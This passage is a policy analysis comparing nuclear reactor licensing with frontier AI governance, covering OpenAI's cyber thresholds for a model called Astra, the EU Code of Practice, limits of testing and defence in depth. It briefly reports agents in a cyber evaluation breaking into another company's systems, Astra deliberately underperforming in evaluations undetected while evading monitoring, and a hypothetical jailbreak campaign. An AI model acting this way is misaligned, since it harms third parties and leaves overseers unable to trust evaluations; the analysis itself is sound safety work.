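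OpenAI sets thresholds for an area of risk only if it can describe a plausible route to severe harm and measure the relevant capability. Dangers that don't yet meet these criteria go into a separate research category, which includes a model's ability to undermine its own safeguards. This approach sensibly keeps the thresholds testable, but a danger may have no threshold merely because nobody has worked out how to test for it.

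For cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the 2025 version, says this threshold "sounds extremely high".

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the Critical level of cyber capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that Astra was the company's first Critical model. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that some of the answers had leaked into the training data,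 so it built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws. In expert-led trials, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of a well-defended operating system.

The 2025 framework gave no safeguards for a Critical model and required OpenAI to halt further development until the company had specified some. *Path to Astra* now describes two routes to harm that safeguards must cover, both during development and after release. Malicious users might carry out attacks with the model, or the model might take harmful actions that nobody authorised. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September after strengthening its protections and pausing some training. It limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026)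 reported the company's warning that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

The threshold led to tighter access and stronger protection before Astra's release. But OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests and judged the results. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that an internal advisory group reviews one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then makes a recommendation to the company's leaders. No outside body had to approve either report before the release.

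### How a threshold differs from a design-basis accident

A design-basis accident specifies what goes wrong, what still works and what result is acceptable. The Critical threshold leaves most of this open:

| | Design-basis accident in the invented reactor | Critical threshold for cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| First event | The feedwater valve closes at full power | None named |
| Protection that still works | Safety-related equipment, with the worst single failure | Not stated |
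| Acceptable result | A dose below 25 rem | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" severe harm |

The threshold is more like the amount of radioactive material in a reactor's core, which was the starting point for early siting analyses. That amount indicates how bad an accident could be and roughly how much protection the plant needs, but not how the accident would happen. According to the forum post on OpenAI's framework, it is similarly "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for the framework's safeguards against misuse.

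The Code comes closer to a design-basis event when it deals with model theft. It requires developers to protect their models against several kinds of attacker and defines one of them precisely, as a group comparable to ten experienced security professionals with several months, up to €1 million and their own attack infrastructure, but no existing access to the company. Nuclear regulators similarly use a *design-basis threat* to describe the attackers that a plant's security must be able to defeat.

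An analyst could write a similar event for misuse of Astra. The same ten people might open 500 accounts, use every published *jailbreak* (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards) and ask for a working attack on a particular operating system. The analyst would assume that the model's own refusals fail completely. The remaining protections, such as request scanners and checks on suspicious accounts, would have to stop the group before it obtained the attack. Testers could run this as a pass-or-fail exercise.

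Average refusal rates don't answer the same question. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for cyber help, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement. Yet if an attacker could make 20 independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one would work is

1 − 0.915²⁰ ≈ 0.83.

The 83% figure shows how little we can learn about a determined group from an average. It isn't an estimate of the actual danger, because real attempts aren't independent and OpenAI has other protections besides the refusals.

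One of OpenAI's tests resembles a design-basis accident because it has a defined start, a pessimistic assumption about protection and a clear pass mark. In July 2026, agents running a cyber evaluation broke into another company's systems. OpenAI recreated the situation with very hard tasks and decoy targets, and left the usual safeguards unable to intervene. GPT-5.6 Sol went after the decoys in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. But OpenAI based the test on something that had already happened, much as the NRC wrote its station blackout rule after experience had exposed a gap. Astra's result is also hard to interpret without the number of tests. If there were 300, its true rate could still be about 1%, which would mean about 10,000 attempts in a million similar tasks.

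### Whether thresholds could rest on risk

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) examines the more direct approach of stating how much risk is too much. British nuclear regulators, for example, consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. The paper recommends that AI companies set limits of this kind and use them to help choose capability thresholds. It recommends relying mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions, because estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable.

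The attack on the water companies shows how this would work. Suppose that a regulator tolerates one such attack in 10,000 years. With 20 groups trying each year and safeguards that fail once in 100, the highest acceptable chance that a group with the model's help succeeds is

0.0001 ÷ (20 × 0.01) = 0.0005,

or one in 2,000. The capability threshold would be the level of skill at which the model pushes the chance above that figure. If 200 groups tried, the limit would be ten times lower. Nobody knows how many groups would try, which is a good reason not to let the calculation make the decision. It would still force a developer to write down its assumption about the number of groups, and others could then challenge it.

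OpenAI doesn't seem to have derived its cyber threshold in this way. On 28 May 2026 it published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets the Code and California's law. The new framework defines severe harm as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. The dollar limit in the Preparedness Framework is more than a hundred times higher. Yet the top cyber tier in the newer document repeats the older one's Critical threshold almost word for word. If OpenAI had worked backwards from the harm it wanted to prevent, two such different limits would probably have led to different capabilities.

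The newer framework also lists no tiers for harmful manipulation, although the Code requires them for all four named risks. OpenAI calls its work on manipulation exploratory and thinks monitoring after release suits the problem better than testing beforehand. The published framework is a summary, so the version OpenAI gives the AI Office may contain more.

### What the law requires

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists requests for information, access to models and recalls among the Commission's powers. However, a developer doesn't need the Commission's permission to release a model. The Code calls for the full safety report by the day of release, but a developer acting in good faith may send it up to 15 working days later if they provide a shorter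 interim report. The public could therefore be using a model for three weeks before the regulator has read the full safety argument.

The closest comparison is with the self-certification of American cars. But a recall works less well for AI if the developer has published the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its behaviour, because anyone who has downloaded them can keep using them.

American states have focused on transparency, as California did in SB 53. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require audits from 2028. Audits would add an outside check, but a company can pass an audit of its procedures without showing that its list of dangers is adequate. The accord that leading AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary, and neither it nor the state laws resemble a reactor licence.

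### The case for licensing

The main argument for a licence is that a few companies currently accept risks on behalf of everyone else. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a company that accepts a 0.01% higher chance that somebody acquires a biological weapon when it releases a model. They consider regulators the most legitimate people to decide whether such a risk is acceptable.

Researchers have suggested putting the burden of proof on developers. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a proposal by Wasil, Clymer and colleagues to require developers to show that certain risks stay below fixed limits, as nuclear operators must.

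*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes one licence for training models with more than 10²⁵ operations, another for data centres that can perform more than 10¹⁷ operations a second, and a third for applications built on licensed models. The regulator could order shutdowns. It would forbid any model without a safety case and ban some capabilities outright, including intelligence beyond the human level in general tasks.

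The thresholds in this scheme would cover many facilities and models. A data centre at the lower limit of 10¹⁷ operations per second would need 10⁸ seconds, or about three years, to train a model at the training limit of 10²⁵ operations, so the second licence would also cover facilities poorly suited to training such models. The experts who drafted the Code warned that hundreds of models could exceed 10²⁵ operations within a few years. A regulator would then have to raise the limit or spread its attention over many models well behind the most capable ones.

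In September 2026 OpenAI said that safety cases should precede frontier training runs. Developers would then make their case earlier than the Code's main deadline, which is the model's release, and with different evidence. In August, OpenAI learned from a few days of evaluations that it couldn't rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, but it already had a model to test. Before training, a developer has to either forecast the model's capabilities or assume the worst and show that its security and isolation would be sufficient. The second option is closer to how engineers treat the feedwater component, and it is probably more convincing.

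### The case against it

One objection to licensing is *regulatory capture*, where an agency comes to serve the companies it oversees. The risk is real when only 5 to 15 such companies exist and they employ most of the experts. The Code's drafters wanted the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people and complained that its hiring rules drove talent elsewhere. Large companies can also afford paperwork that might put a smaller rival out of business, so a call by OpenAI for safety cases may be sincere and still serve its interests. But companies now set and apply their own thresholds, which gives them even more influence than licensing would. The objection is a better argument for a well-staffed, independent regulator than against licensing.

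Measurement is a harder problem. A licence needs a test that an unsafe model would fail, but OpenAI describes its evaluations as proxies in its own framework. The company treats a result as the least a model can do, since better tools or prompts may bring out more. If it can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it assumes the model has, a cautious rule similar to the NRC's use of an upper confidence bound. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being detected. Astra was following OpenAI's instructions, and OpenAI found it better behaved overall than its predecessor, but a regulator who relied on low scores would need some way to rule out deliberate underperformance. Koessler and colleagues add that limits on risk could tempt companies to produce artificially low estimates.

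Early reactor regulators granted licences despite poor measurement because they could rely on the containment building. For a model that runs only on the developer's computers, restricted access and monitoring might play a similar role, though nobody can calculate how much would get past them the way engineers can calculate how much a containment building leaks.

Other critics reject the nuclear comparison itself. Hatz reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI and lists the common objections: AI has uses throughout the economy, software is hard to detect, private companies lead its development, and people disagree about the danger. Hatz replies that the comparison can still supply useful concepts, warnings and bold ideas, and that even finding out a nuclear policy would fail for AI is a lesson. This is a good defence of studying nuclear regulation, but it gives little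 support to a reactor-style licence, since Hatz accepts that the two technologies would have to be much more alike for a policy to be transferred directly.

Kierans and colleagues defend a narrower comparison with civil nuclear power, which avoids the objections that apply only to weapons. They also cite Japan as a warning, writing that before the Fukushima disaster its system encouraged people to overlook uncomfortable knowledge while formally complying with the rules. An AI licence tied to four named risks could have the same effect if developers came to treat those four as the only ones they had to address.

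Speed may be the most awkward difference in practice. OpenAI released the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity in February 2026 and named its first Critical model in September. A regulator who took a year to review each model would still have been reviewing the first when OpenAI named the second. Reviewing the safeguards and the developer's methods separately from each model would save time, unless the next model has a capability those safeguards weren't meant to contain.

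## Why no list of failures can be shown to be complete

A reactor's initiating events, a robotaxi's driving scenarios and the four named risks in the EU's Code of Practice all come from people trying to think of what could go wrong. Most engineers would admit that such a list might have gaps. A stronger claim is that nobody can ever show that it has none. The argument is short:

1. A safety analysis covers only the conditions that somebody considered.
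2. In use, systems also meet conditions that nobody considered.
3. Testing before approval can't show that those conditions are harmless, or rare enough to ignore.
4. Every approval therefore rests partly on conditions that nobody analysed.

A list could still be complete, through hard work or luck, but the people who wrote it could not know that it was. The opening premise is close to true by definition, although one pessimistic calculation can cover milder cases that nobody listed. The claims about use and about testing need evidence.

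### Too many combinations to check

Suppose 100 things about the invented plant can each be in one of two states. A pump is on or off, a valve is open or shut, a sensor works or doesn't. There are 4,950 ways to choose two of these things, and each pair can be in four states, which makes 19,800 combinations in all. For three things at a time, there are about 1.3 million. For all 100 at once, there are 2¹⁰⁰, about 10³⁰, which is far too many for any computer to check.

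Ten well-chosen tests can cover all 19,800 pairs of settings, because each test sets all 100 conditions and so covers 4,950 pairs at once. Software testers often use this method, but it becomes impractical for accidents that need, say, six conditions together, because there are about 76 billion combinations of six. These counts also ignore timing, and ten events can happen in about 3.6 million different orders.

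The large number of possible combinations doesn't prove much by itself, because most are harmless and many have the same effect. If feedwater stops reaching the steam generator, the fuel heats up in much the same way whichever valve or pump caused it. An analyst can therefore group combinations and check the worst member of each group, as the NRC's staff recommend. But the analyst has to know which group a combination belongs to and which member is the worst, and people have got this wrong.

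### The small leak at Three Mile Island

Before 1979, analysts studying cooling accidents in American reactors concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe. They generally assumed that a plant able to survive the largest break could also survive a smaller leak.

The accident at Three Mile Island began with a loss of feedwater, as in the example of the invented plant. The pressure rose and a relief valve opened on the pressuriser, a tank that controls the pressure of the reactor's cooling water. The reactor shut down and the pressure fell, but the valve stuck open and cooling water kept escaping. Emergency pumps started automatically to replace the lost water.

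The operators judged how much water the reactor held by the level in the pressuriser. After a large pipe break, that level would have dropped sharply. Because this leak was through a stuck valve at the top of the pressuriser, the level rose while the reactor was losing water. The operators concluded that the system was too full and cut back the emergency pumps. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Nobody shut the backup valve next to it for more than two hours, according to *Strategies for Nuclear Structures Under DEC, BDBA and Unforeseen Events* (Liu, 2025). By then the small leak had uncovered the core, as analysts had expected large pipe breaks to do.

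The Three Mile Island accident was at least partly foreseen, though people often cite it as one that nobody foresaw. The AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), by Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf, points out that the 1975 Reactor Safety Study had rated this type of accident among the most probable. In 1977 a relief valve had also stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and operators had also cut back the emergency cooling, but the reactor was at low power and they found the leak in time.

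Three Mile Island is therefore evidence that analysts can list an accident but omit the detail that makes it dangerous, which in this case was how the leak would look from the control room. It is only weak evidence that they can't think of such accidents. A complete list would have to include how each failure looks to the people who must respond, so it would be much longer than a list of broken parts.

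### Failures that interact, and failures of theory

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow built a general theory on the accident at Three Mile Island. He argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in the long run in systems that are both *interactively complex* and *tightly coupled*. The parts of an interactively complex system affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators can't easily see. When the system is also tightly coupled, one step follows another too quickly for people to step in. Each failure at Three Mile Island was minor, and Perrow thought that designers could never work out beforehand all the ways in which minor failures might combine.

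This theory is hard to test because it doesn't predict how many accidents to expect. Perrow considered nuclear plants among the most dangerous systems of this kind, yet few reactor cores have melted in about 20,000 reactor-years. His critics also note that better instruments and training would probably have prevented the accident he started from. But later studies support the more modest claim that unplanned combinations of failures keep occurring. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* says that investigators of past nuclear accidents have repeatedly found complex and sometimes unpredictable combinations of technical, human and organisational failures.

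Another sociologist, John Downer, uses the term *epistemic accident* for an accident that happens because a reasonable engineering belief was false. His example is an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 that lost a large part of its cabin roof in flight in 1988, after nearly 90,000 flights. A flight attendant died. Engineers had expected a crack in the fuselage to tear open a small flap and let the air out safely. Instead, many tiny cracks along a row of rivets joined up. Downer argues that more testing of the same kind wouldn't have helped, because the engineers had used their belief about cracks to design the tests.

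US investigators put more of the blame on the airline, whose inspections had missed the damage. Both explanations may be correct, since inspectors look hardest for the damage that theory predicts. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington state is a clearer example of inadequate theory. In 1940 it twisted apart in a wind of only 64 kilometres per hour, and Liu describes how the collapse led engineers to study the aerodynamics of bridges.

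Downer's examples are probably a greater obstacle to completing a list than Perrow's. With an accurate model of the plant, a fast enough computer might one day search a very large number of Perrow's combinations. But if the model itself is wrong, searching it more thoroughly won't reveal the error. Downer credits much of the safety of airliners to manufacturers changing their designs slowly, so that years of service expose such errors. A learned component retrained every few months never builds up a comparable service record. Engineers also have no theory of what a neural network does between test cases that is as good as their theory of how metal cracks.

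A third kind of gap is a hazard that is listed but underestimated. The tsunami that struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in 2011 was about 14 metres high, but the design basis at the time allowed for only 5.7 metres. Tsunamis were on the list, so a reviewer who checked only for missing entries would have missed the problem.

### What testing can't rule out

Testing for long enough to show that the gaps left by analysis are unimportant can be impractical. As with reactor events that have never occurred, after *n* trials without a failure a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. This is because a component with failure probability *p* gets through *n* trials with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. Supporting the airliner target would take three billion hours of testing, or about 340,000 years.

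In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion by calculating how long a tester would wait to see one failure. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, the average wait is 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut that to 114 years.

They also examined whether testers could get there faster by fixing each bug as it appeared and extrapolating the improvement. In one experiment, a program gave wrong answers to 98% of its inputs after the removal of the first bug, and to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after the removal of 23 bugs. Running at ten inputs a second, it would take about 340,000 years just for the last of those to show up. (It is a coincidence that this matches the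 earlier figure.)

The numbers are more manageable for cars because people tolerate more crashes. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, starts from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without killing anyone to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse. That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. To measure the death rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years.

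Fleets are much larger now than when Kalra and Paddock wrote. At the same speed, 3,000 cars driving ten hours a day would cover 275 million miles in a year. But regulators have usually already allowed a fleet of that size to carry passengers, so its record comes too late to support the first approval. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, Ladkin did not consider the calculations outdated.

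Testing works much better for equipment that rarely has to act. Butler and Finelli show that if a system receives one input a day and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, testers can get through the equivalent of 1.14 million years in about 16 months. The shutdown system in the invented plant is a bit like this. About 30,000 simulated emergencies without a failure would support the claim that it fails less than once in 10,000 demands. The feedwater component issues a command every second, so testers can't use the same shortcut. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though doing so is unlikely to be practical in every case. Even so, Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, considers the levels that anyone can justify scientifically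 "relatively modest".

Testing a shutdown system on even 30,000 simulated emergencies helps only if they resemble real ones. Someone has to choose the simulations, and the obvious source is the list of known accidents. The system might therefore pass every test and still fail in an emergency that is not on the list.

A better objection is that no sensible company begins a test knowing nothing about its product. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* suggested asking how much the driving adds to the confidence that a maker already had. Suppose that the designers of the feedwater component think there is a 10% chance that it has a hidden flaw, and that it then runs for 30,000 hours without trouble. If the flaw would show itself once in 10,000 hours, a clean record that long would be only 5% likely with the flaw present. The chance that the flaw exists drops to

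(0.1 × 0.05) ÷ (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.006,

or 0.6%. That is an impressive gain from less than four years of running.

If the flaw caused a failure only once in 10 million hours, a system with the flaw would still have a 99.7% chance of producing the clean record, so the chance of a flaw would stay at almost exactly 10%. Testing removes doubts about common failures fairly quickly but does almost nothing to remove doubts about rare ones. A designer's confidence that there are no rare flaws has to come from the earlier analysis, whose completeness was already in doubt.

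All these calculations assume that conditions don't change. The same contributor says this assumption is usually wrong but still finds the calculations useful, because a claim that fails even under ideal conditions is clearly too optimistic.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

Statisticians can sometimes estimate how much is missing from a record without knowing what is missing. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a method for doing this while breaking German codes during the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953.

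Imagine that the operators of 100 plants with the feedwater component log 10,000 disturbances and sort them into types. Some types, such as a failed heater, appear hundreds of times, while 120 appear only once. The *Good-Turing estimate* of the chance that the next disturbance will be of a new type is

120 ÷ 10,000 = 0.012,

or 1.2%. To see why, take one disturbance out of the log at random and ask whether its type appears anywhere else. For 120 of the 10,000 it doesn't, so each of those would have looked new to someone who had seen all the others. The next disturbance should be new about as often.

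This estimate lets people measure how often systems in use meet unlisted conditions. An estimate of 1.2% would mean that about one in 83 disturbances is of a type not yet in the log. Makers of automated cars who follow ISO 21448 could use it to measure how often they still find new scenarios.

The method estimates the share of future events that will be new, but not whether any of them will be dangerous. The estimate also depends on how finely people sort the events. If the operators recorded the exact temperature each time, nearly every disturbance would be unique and the estimate would approach 100%. If they used only ten broad types, it would probably be zero, which would be no more believable. The method also assumes that future disturbances come from the same mix as past ones, so it can't account for the first earthquake or the first plant with a new type of sensor. It is probably most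 useful when a high estimate warns that a list is far from complete, because a low estimate doesn't show that the list is nearly finished.

### Protection that doesn't depend on the list

Safety engineers have long known about these problems, and they have ways to protect a plant against failures that nobody has listed.

One approach is to analyse the loss of a function, such as the supply of feedwater, whatever the cause. The analysis also covers causes nobody has imagined. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' December 2025 *Summary Report* describes how one member organised a draft plan for reviewing the Xe-100 reactors in Texas around five such functions: keeping radioactive material in the fuel, controlling the heat produced, removing heat, keeping water and steam out, and preserving the core's shape.

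At Three Mile Island, analysing functions worked for the equipment but not for the operators. Analysts had considered a loss of cooling water, and the emergency pumps they had called for started. But the operators could also control the pumps, and the analysis hadn't prepared them for a leak that made the pressuriser look full. Analysing functions also works less well when a function goes wrong without stopping. The slow swing in feedwater flow never interrupts the supply, so an analysis of lost feedwater would miss it.

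*System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, is better at finding problems of that kind. The analysts first agree on the losses they want to prevent and the dangerous states that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of everything that gives commands, including people and software, and the information that each one receives. For every command, they ask how it could be unsafe in four ways:

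| How the command could be unsafe | Example at the invented plant |
|---|---|
| It is missing | The component doesn't open the valve as the water level falls |
| It comes when it shouldn't | The component closes the valve at full power |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | Each correction comes a few seconds late |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The component keeps adding water after the level has recovered |

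Finally, the analysts look for possible causes of each unsafe command, such as a faulty sensor or an operator who is mistaken about the plant's state.

Analysts can use STPA to find problems that arise without anything breaking, which makes it a good match for learned components. The row on late corrections leads almost directly to the slow swing. If every correction comes late, the level overshoots, the next correction overshoots the other way, and the flow keeps swinging. The analysts can work this out without knowing what inside the network would cause the delay. But they would still have to realise that a swinging flow can wear out a pipe, and they might not if their list of dangerous states covered only hot fuel and high pressure.

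Leveson and her colleagues report that STPA finds the problems that older methods find, and many more, particularly in software and human decisions. Much of that evidence comes from people who developed or favour the method, and it doesn't show that STPA finds every problem. STPA replaces an open-ended list of failures with a shorter list of losses, dangerous states and commands. That list can also have gaps, but a reviewer has a better chance of noticing them. STPA doesn't estimate how often events occur, so an applicant would need something else to show that an event belongs outside the design basis.

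The third approach is to rely on physical limits, such as the stop that keeps the invented plant's feedwater valve partly open. Some new reactors use physical limits for the whole plant. The draft review plan for the Xe-100 gives high priority to start-up tests showing that the reactor protects itself even if the automatic shutdown doesn't act. Passing these tests would be evidence about every accident in which the shutdown fails and the rest of the plant is in the tested state, including accidents nobody has listed.

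Physical limits hold only in the conditions that people had in mind when they relied on them. The Xe-100 uses helium to cool a core made largely of graphite. Water leaking in could corrode the graphite and raise the power, so keeping water out is one of the five functions. Although the same draft organises the review by function, it still gives high priority to whether the applicant's list of hazards is complete and whether the plant could cope with failures that nobody has analysed.

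Three Mile Island also provides the best evidence for physical limits. Hydrogen from the damaged core burned inside the containment and suddenly raised the pressure by about 0.2 megapascals. Liu notes that this was within the building's design basis, and that nearby residents received negligible doses of radiation. Engineers had made the building strong mainly to withstand a large pipe break, but it also withstood the hydrogen burn because pressure has much the same effect on a wall whether it comes from steam or from burning hydrogen.

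All three approaches work best when harm has to pass through a few known channels. Radioactive material in the invented reactor can reach the public only by escaping the fuel, then the cooling system, and then the building. Engineers who know those three barriers well can leave many causes unlisted. Johnson and Butler similarly argue in *Design for Validation* that accurate reliability analysis of aircraft computers is feasible only if designers keep the number of interacting components low and the interactions between their failures simple.

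Cars can cause harm through more channels. A low speed limit reduces the harm from nearly every collision, whatever caused it, but it did not help the patient in San Francisco who was waiting while a stalled robotaxi blocked an ambulance. For a general-purpose AI model, the number of channels depends on how people use it. A model that attacks computers needs a network connection, which its developer can cut or monitor, but a model that gives dangerous advice to millions of users causes harm through what those users do next, and nobody can list or block all of their possible actions.

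### Whether AI can help to write the list

AI might at least make the list longer, because a language model can read every published accident report. An AI tool tested by the US Energy Department produced 208 pages in about a day, which looks like a step in this direction, though the test was narrower than the headlines suggested. Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) explains that the 208 pages were one chapter of an application for a generic gas-cooled reactor. The tool, made by a start-up called Everstar, looked up passages in safety analyses that experts had already written and rearranged them in the NRC's format, with citations.

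An expert who read the result called it "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document", meaning a first draft. The source documents were preliminary, and a department spokesperson said that gaps in them limited how complete the output could be. The test therefore showed that AI can reformat a list of failures quickly, but nobody used it to look for failures that the experts had missed. The spokesperson did say that the tool could spot missing or inconsistent information across documents, which would help catch an accident that appears in one analysis but not in another.

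The tool also had trouble telling safety limits from operating ranges. At the invented plant, the fuel might normally run at up to 600°C and start to fail at 1,200°C. A draft that gave 1,200°C as the top of the normal range would remove the whole safety margin on paper, and the sentence would look ordinary.

Guerra and Khlaaf oppose this use of AI altogether. They argue that licensing is meant to make the people responsible for a plant understand its dangers, and that writing the documents helps them do so. They also expect reviewers to trust fluent text too readily, and think that checking it properly could take longer than writing it. They cite a NASA review that found no evidence that language models can write sound safety arguments and warned that automation "might set the human up to fail". *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process*, a separate policy page from the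 AI Now Institute, calls on the federal government to prohibit generative AI in this work.

Part of their evidence is weaker than it looks. They cite a 2024 test in which leading models correctly answered fewer than half of a set of factual questions. Those models are well out of date, and the test measured what they could recall without looking anything up, whereas Everstar's tool works from documents. A finding that AI made experienced programmers 19% slower is from early 2025 and concerns a different job. A complete ban also seems too broad, since it would presumably stop an engineer from using AI to check that two chapters agree.

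The concern about omissions is much harder to answer. If an AI draft lists 200 initiating events and leaves out five, a reviewer who carefully checks all 200 will find every mistake in them but none of the five missing events. Myron Hecht and Vicki Bier gave a small example in notes for the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which don't represent the committee's official view. They asked a language model to list commercial products for monitoring equipment, checked the answers by hand, and removed three suspect ones, leaving five. Their check could not have shown which products the model had left out. The same notes include a hypothetical failure in which an AI assistant designs a pressuriser and omits the relief valve.

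The Energy Department's plans for checking may not solve this. A newsletter article, *They're Using AI to License Reactors. Is Anyone Accounting for the AI?*, quotes the department as saying that a "reviewing agent" will compare AI-generated documents with the NRC's guidance. That should catch a missing section, but it would catch a missing accident only if the guidance mentions it, which is less likely for a new type of reactor. Human experts would also review the drafts. Nicholas Buggs, an official in the NRC's technology office, told a symposium that "we're always validating" what AI produces, according to FedScoop. But people validating a document usually start from what it contains, so they may also miss an accident that it leaves out.

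AI would probably be more useful if the engineers first searched for failures themselves and then asked it what they had missed. They could quickly discard bad suggestions, and a good one might reveal a gap. They would also have done the thinking that Guerra and Khlaaf want to protect. The NRC's staff already want applicants to use old lists of accidents in this way.

Comparing the two searches would also give a rough idea of what both had missed. Suppose that the engineers find 90 initiating events and the AI finds 80, of which 72 are on both lists. The engineers found 72 of the AI's 80, or 90%. If they also found 90% of everything there is to find, the total is

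90 ÷ 0.9 = 100.

The two lists together contain 98 events, so an estimated two are missing from both. Biologists use the same method to count fish in a lake. It works only if the two searches are independent, but a language model trained on the engineers' own textbooks and accident reports is likely to miss many of the same events they do. The number missing could therefore be much higher than two.

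## Defence in depth and the failures that layers share

If engineers and AI tools can miss the same accident, a plant needs protection that works even when its list of accidents is incomplete. Engineers therefore put several layers of protection between a failure and the public. A layer can stop a failure nobody foresaw if it reacts to the effect rather than the cause. For example, the invented plant's shutdown system drops the control rods when the water level falls too low, whether the learned component closed the valve or a pipe burst.

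Engineers call this *defence in depth*. Part 53 (eCFR, *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants*, 2026) defines it as "two or more independent and redundant layers of defense" in a plant's design and operating procedures. The layers compensate for uncertainties, and the plant may not rely exclusively on any one of them, "no matter how robust". They can include access controls and emergency plans as well as equipment.

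The IAEA describes five levels of defence:

| Level | Purpose | At the invented plant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent failures | Engineers test the learned component thoroughly and fit a stop that keeps the valve partly open |
| 2 | Detect and correct abnormal operation | A conventional controller takes over when the water level strays |
| 3 | Control accidents within the design basis | The separate shutdown system drops the rods and the backup pumps start |
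| 4 | Limit severe accidents | Operators bring in portable pumps, and the containment holds what escapes from the fuel |
| 5 | Limit the harm from a release | People nearby take shelter or leave |

Level 1 depends heavily on the list of failures, since nobody can test the component on an input they haven't thought of. Level 5 hardly depends on the list, because people can shelter from a radioactive cloud whatever released it, but by then the plant's protections have failed.

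The slow swing in feedwater flow might get past levels 1 and 2, because the flow never strays far from normal. When the worn pipe breaks, the water level falls, and level 3 responds as it would to any other loss of feedwater. But the backup pumps will help only if they deliver water through a different pipe.

### When layers fail together

A *common-cause failure* is the failure of several components or layers from one shared cause, such as that broken pipe. Even an occasional one can cancel most of the benefit of a second layer. If two layers each fail once in 1,000 demands and are independent, they fail together with a probability of

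0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001,

or once in a million demands. Now suppose that 5% of each layer's failures have a cause that disables both. The probability that both fail becomes

0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.00005 + 0.000001 = 0.000051,

or about 5 in 100,000, some 50 times as often. Nearly all of that comes from the shared causes.

A third layer of the same kind would hardly help. If the layers failed independently, it would lower the total to one in a billion, but if the shared causes disable it too, the total stays near 5 in 100,000. Cutting the shared portion from 5% to 1% would lower the total to about 1 in 100,000, so an engineer with money for one improvement should usually look for shared causes before buying another copy.

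At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, the earthquake cut the plant off from the electricity grid, and the emergency diesel generators started as planned. The tsunami then flooded generators and the electrical equipment connecting them to the plant, leaving only one of the 13 generators supplying power.

Shared sensors can have the same effect on a smaller scale. If the learned component and the shutdown system shared a water-level sensor that stuck at a high reading, the component would cut the flow and the shutdown system wouldn't react. The invented plant has separate sensors for this reason, and the NRC's General Design Criteria limit the connections between control and protection systems.

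For pumps and valves, analysts can estimate the shared portion of failures from records of equipment that failed together, but this is harder for software. If both layers ran the same program on the same readings, nearly every programming error would affect both, and the second layer would protect the plant only against broken hardware.

### What the NRC requires of digital safety systems

American regulators worried about shared failures before reactors had much software. In early 1969 the AEC asked reactor manufacturers to examine their designs for such failures, according to *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), the NRC's guidance for its reviewers. The guidance also warns that, apart from a few fairly simple designs, nobody can fully test a digital system or know all the ways it might fail.

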